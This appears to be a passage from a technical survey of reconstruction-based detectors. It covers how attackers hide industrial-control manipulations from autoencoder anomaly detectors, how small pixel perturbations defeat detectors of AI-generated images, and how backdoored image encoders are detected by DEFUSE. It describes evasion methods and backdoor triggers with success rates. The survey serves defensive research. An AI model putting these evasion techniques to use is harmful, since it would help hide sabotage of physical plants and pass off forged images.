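- A *learned* attack uses the attacker's own autoencoder, trained on recorded normal readings, to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The attacker knows only that the detector relies on reconstruction.

Without concealment, the detector flagged 60% of the time steps under attack in the simulated network and 68% in WADI. These are the shares it flagged with concealment:

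| Sensors under the attacker's control | Replay | White-box search | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, all | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Simulated network, one controller's | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, one controller's | 64% | 12% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every sensor needs no machine learning, because replayed readings are genuine normal data. In the simulated network, replay did better than the white-box search, which had a limited number of attempts. The 14% therefore doesn't measure protection against a white-box attacker, who could also use replay.

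An attack is harder to hide when the attacker controls only one controller's sensors, mainly because the false readings have to agree with the true ones. The thermometer detector misses a fire that heats both sensors to 100 degrees. But if an attacker replays a normal reading of 1 on only one of them, the pair becomes (1, 100), and the error rises from 0 to about 2,450.

Erba and colleagues observed this effect in the simulated network. They had the attacker replay sensors chosen from those that the white-box search had changed most often. The detector flagged more time steps than it did without concealment unless the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors. They conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than about 95% of the sensors, but their results do not support a general rule. Replaying one controller's sensors in the same network lowered the share of time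 steps flagged from 60% to 36%, and in WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen sensors also helped the attacker.

The white-box search and the learned attack account for the relations between sensors, so they work better when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. In WADI, altering 4 of the 82 sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12. One likely reason is that the detector averages the squared errors. If a few sensors produce most of the total, lowering their errors brings the average below the threshold.

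The learned attack normally reads all the sensors even when it can alter only some of them. When it could read only the compromised controller's sensors, the detector flagged 39% of the time steps in the simulated network and 45% in WADI. These rates are higher than when the attack read every sensor, but well below the original 60% and 68%. The attack also worked in the simulated network against a recurrent and a convolutional detector, although Erba and colleagues had not adapted it to either.

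Recall here is measured per time step, which probably exaggerates the attacker's success, since a detector that flags only 12% of them might still alert an operator in time. A test on the working WADI plant gives a better idea of what an operator would notice. Erba and colleagues manipulated the plant in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector flagged four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when they were concealed with either the white-box search or the learned attack. The attacker controlled all 62 recorded sensors, so the test does not show what would happen if the attacker controlled only a few.

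The learned attack needed about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings, which is fast enough because the plant recorded one set every 10 seconds. Erba and colleagues say that authenticating all sensor signals would prevent the falsification at the plant, though it would somewhat hinder normal operation. An attacker who had broken into the computer that runs the detector could still change the readings there.

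### When a low error is the warning sign

In latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, a diffusion model produces a latent code, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into pixels. Because every generated image is an output of that decoder, the same autoencoder should reconstruct it more accurately than a photograph. AEROBLADE (2024) uses this to detect synthetic images by their low reconstruction error. The method requires no training, only access to the generator's autoencoder. A defender who does not know which generator made an image can try several autoencoders and keep the lowest error.

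In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE, which Ricker and Fischer had helped design, and two successors. All three detectors measure reconstruction error with LPIPS, which compares two images using features from a pretrained network.

The successors try to correct for images that are easy to copy for other reasons, such as a photograph of a clear sky. HFI computes

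score = d(x, AE(x)) − d(blur(x), AE(blur(x)))

where AE(x) is the copy of the image x and d is the LPIPS distance. Subtracting the error of a blurred version leaves mainly the error on fine detail. RDD also compares the image with a rotated version of itself, because rotation makes a synthetic image harder to copy but has little effect on a real one. It can add a score from the diffusion model, which measures how well that model restores the image's latent code.

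If a detector treats low reconstruction error as the sign of a synthetic image, a forger has to make the image harder to reconstruct without visibly changing it. Demchenko and colleagues tried two attacks. The latent attack moves the image's code as far as possible from the original code, and the pixel attack directly increases the distance between the image and its reconstruction. They altered 300 synthetic images from three generators, left 100 real photographs unchanged and measured the detector's AUC.

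Detection was generally no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5 or less) once the attack could change each colour value by 3 or 4 steps out of 255. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score altered synthetic images as more genuine than real photographs. The pixel attack was the stronger of the two. RDD was slightly more robust than HFI, and HFI was more robust than AEROBLADE. With about 100 synthetic images per generator, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so small differences between detectors mean little.

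Such small changes are enough because the forger, unlike an attacker who only wants to fool a classifier, chooses them to throw off the autoencoder itself. The copy can therefore change much more than the image did. The pixel attack was considerably weaker when it used squared error instead of LPIPS as its distance measure, and it no longer defeated HFI or RDD when those detectors used only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.

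The forger usually has good access to the detector too, because it works best with the autoencoder of the generator that made the image, and anyone who runs an open model already has that autoencoder. Using a different autoencoder does not solve the problem, since images altered against one still misled detectors that used the others. A forger who uses a closed service such as Midjourney may not have the exact autoencoder, and the researchers expect attacks to be less effective in that case.

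Ordinary image processing did not reliably remove the alterations. Light JPEG compression improved detection a little, but stronger compression also made unaltered images harder to classify, which outweighed the benefit. Flagging very high errors as well as low ones probably wouldn't help much, because the attacker can stop altering the image once its error looks typical of a photograph.

The claim that people cannot see the changes needs some caution because it rests on similarity measures rather than a test with viewers. Demchenko and colleagues also concede that the pixel attack becomes more apparent. At 3 steps out of 255, the LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38 for the pixel attack and 0.24 for the latent attack.

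RDD's diffusion-model score gave some protection against the attacks. The main tests excluded this score, but a later test used it on 100 Midjourney images. It performed close to chance on unaltered images but improved as the alterations grew, because they pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. Including it in RDD clearly weakened the latent attack but helped much less against the pixel attack. Neither attack was designed to fool this score, so the result does not show how RDD would perform if a forger targeted both of its parts at once.

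### Backdoors in image encoders

Many applications rely on a large pretrained encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content. Someone who tampers with the encoder's training can install a *backdoor*. The encoder then works normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. It gives every image with the trigger almost the same numbers as a target chosen by the attacker, such as a banana.

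*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) looks for such images by adapting a pretrained diffusion model to generate an image from the encoder's output, then comparing the result with the original. If a photograph of a dog contains the trigger, the generated image may show a banana. Like Frosst and colleagues' capsule detector, this method checks whether an input matches what the network has recognised in it.

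The description leaves out most of the visual detail, so even a good drawing of the same dog will differ from the original in posture and background. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the two images by meaning. They pass both through DINOv2, an independently trained encoder, and flag the input if the similarity of the two outputs is too low. This made a large difference to the AUC:

| Backdoor | Pixel distance | Structural similarity | DINOv2 similarity |
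|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Backdoor | 0.735 | 0.660 | 0.997 |
| CTRL | 0.605 | 0.682 | 0.902 |
| BadEncoder | 0.689 | 0.628 | 0.931 |

DEFUSE's average precision against seven backdoors ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, while several older methods scored about 0.5 on most of them. It did much worse when triggers were rare. When only 1% of the images contained a trigger and at most 10% of the data could be discarded, DEFUSE filtered only the CLIP Backdoor attack effectively. Adding a classifier improved the results, but training it requires 10,000 clean images.

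Chen and colleagues also used the diffusion model to clean images instead of flagging them. This reduced the CLIP Backdoor attack's success rate from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the encoder then recognised only 22% of the cleaned images correctly.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole detector and faintly altered images containing a trigger to make each image and its drawing more similar, as measured by DINOv2. The alteration changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255 and lowered the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the image before the check restored the AUC to 0.90, presumably because the noise disrupted the alteration.

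An AUC of 0.78 under a white-box attack is better than most detectors in this field have achieved, but the attack took only 20 steps, and a longer one might have lowered the AUC further. The AUC of 0.90 with added noise is even less certain because it assumes an attacker who does not expect the noise. An attacker who does expect it could look for an alteration that works for most random draws, as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout. The paper also describes adding the noise to adversarial images. A real defender would not know which images are adversarial and would have to add noise to all of them, which could make the reconstructions of harmless images less accurate and cause more false alarms.
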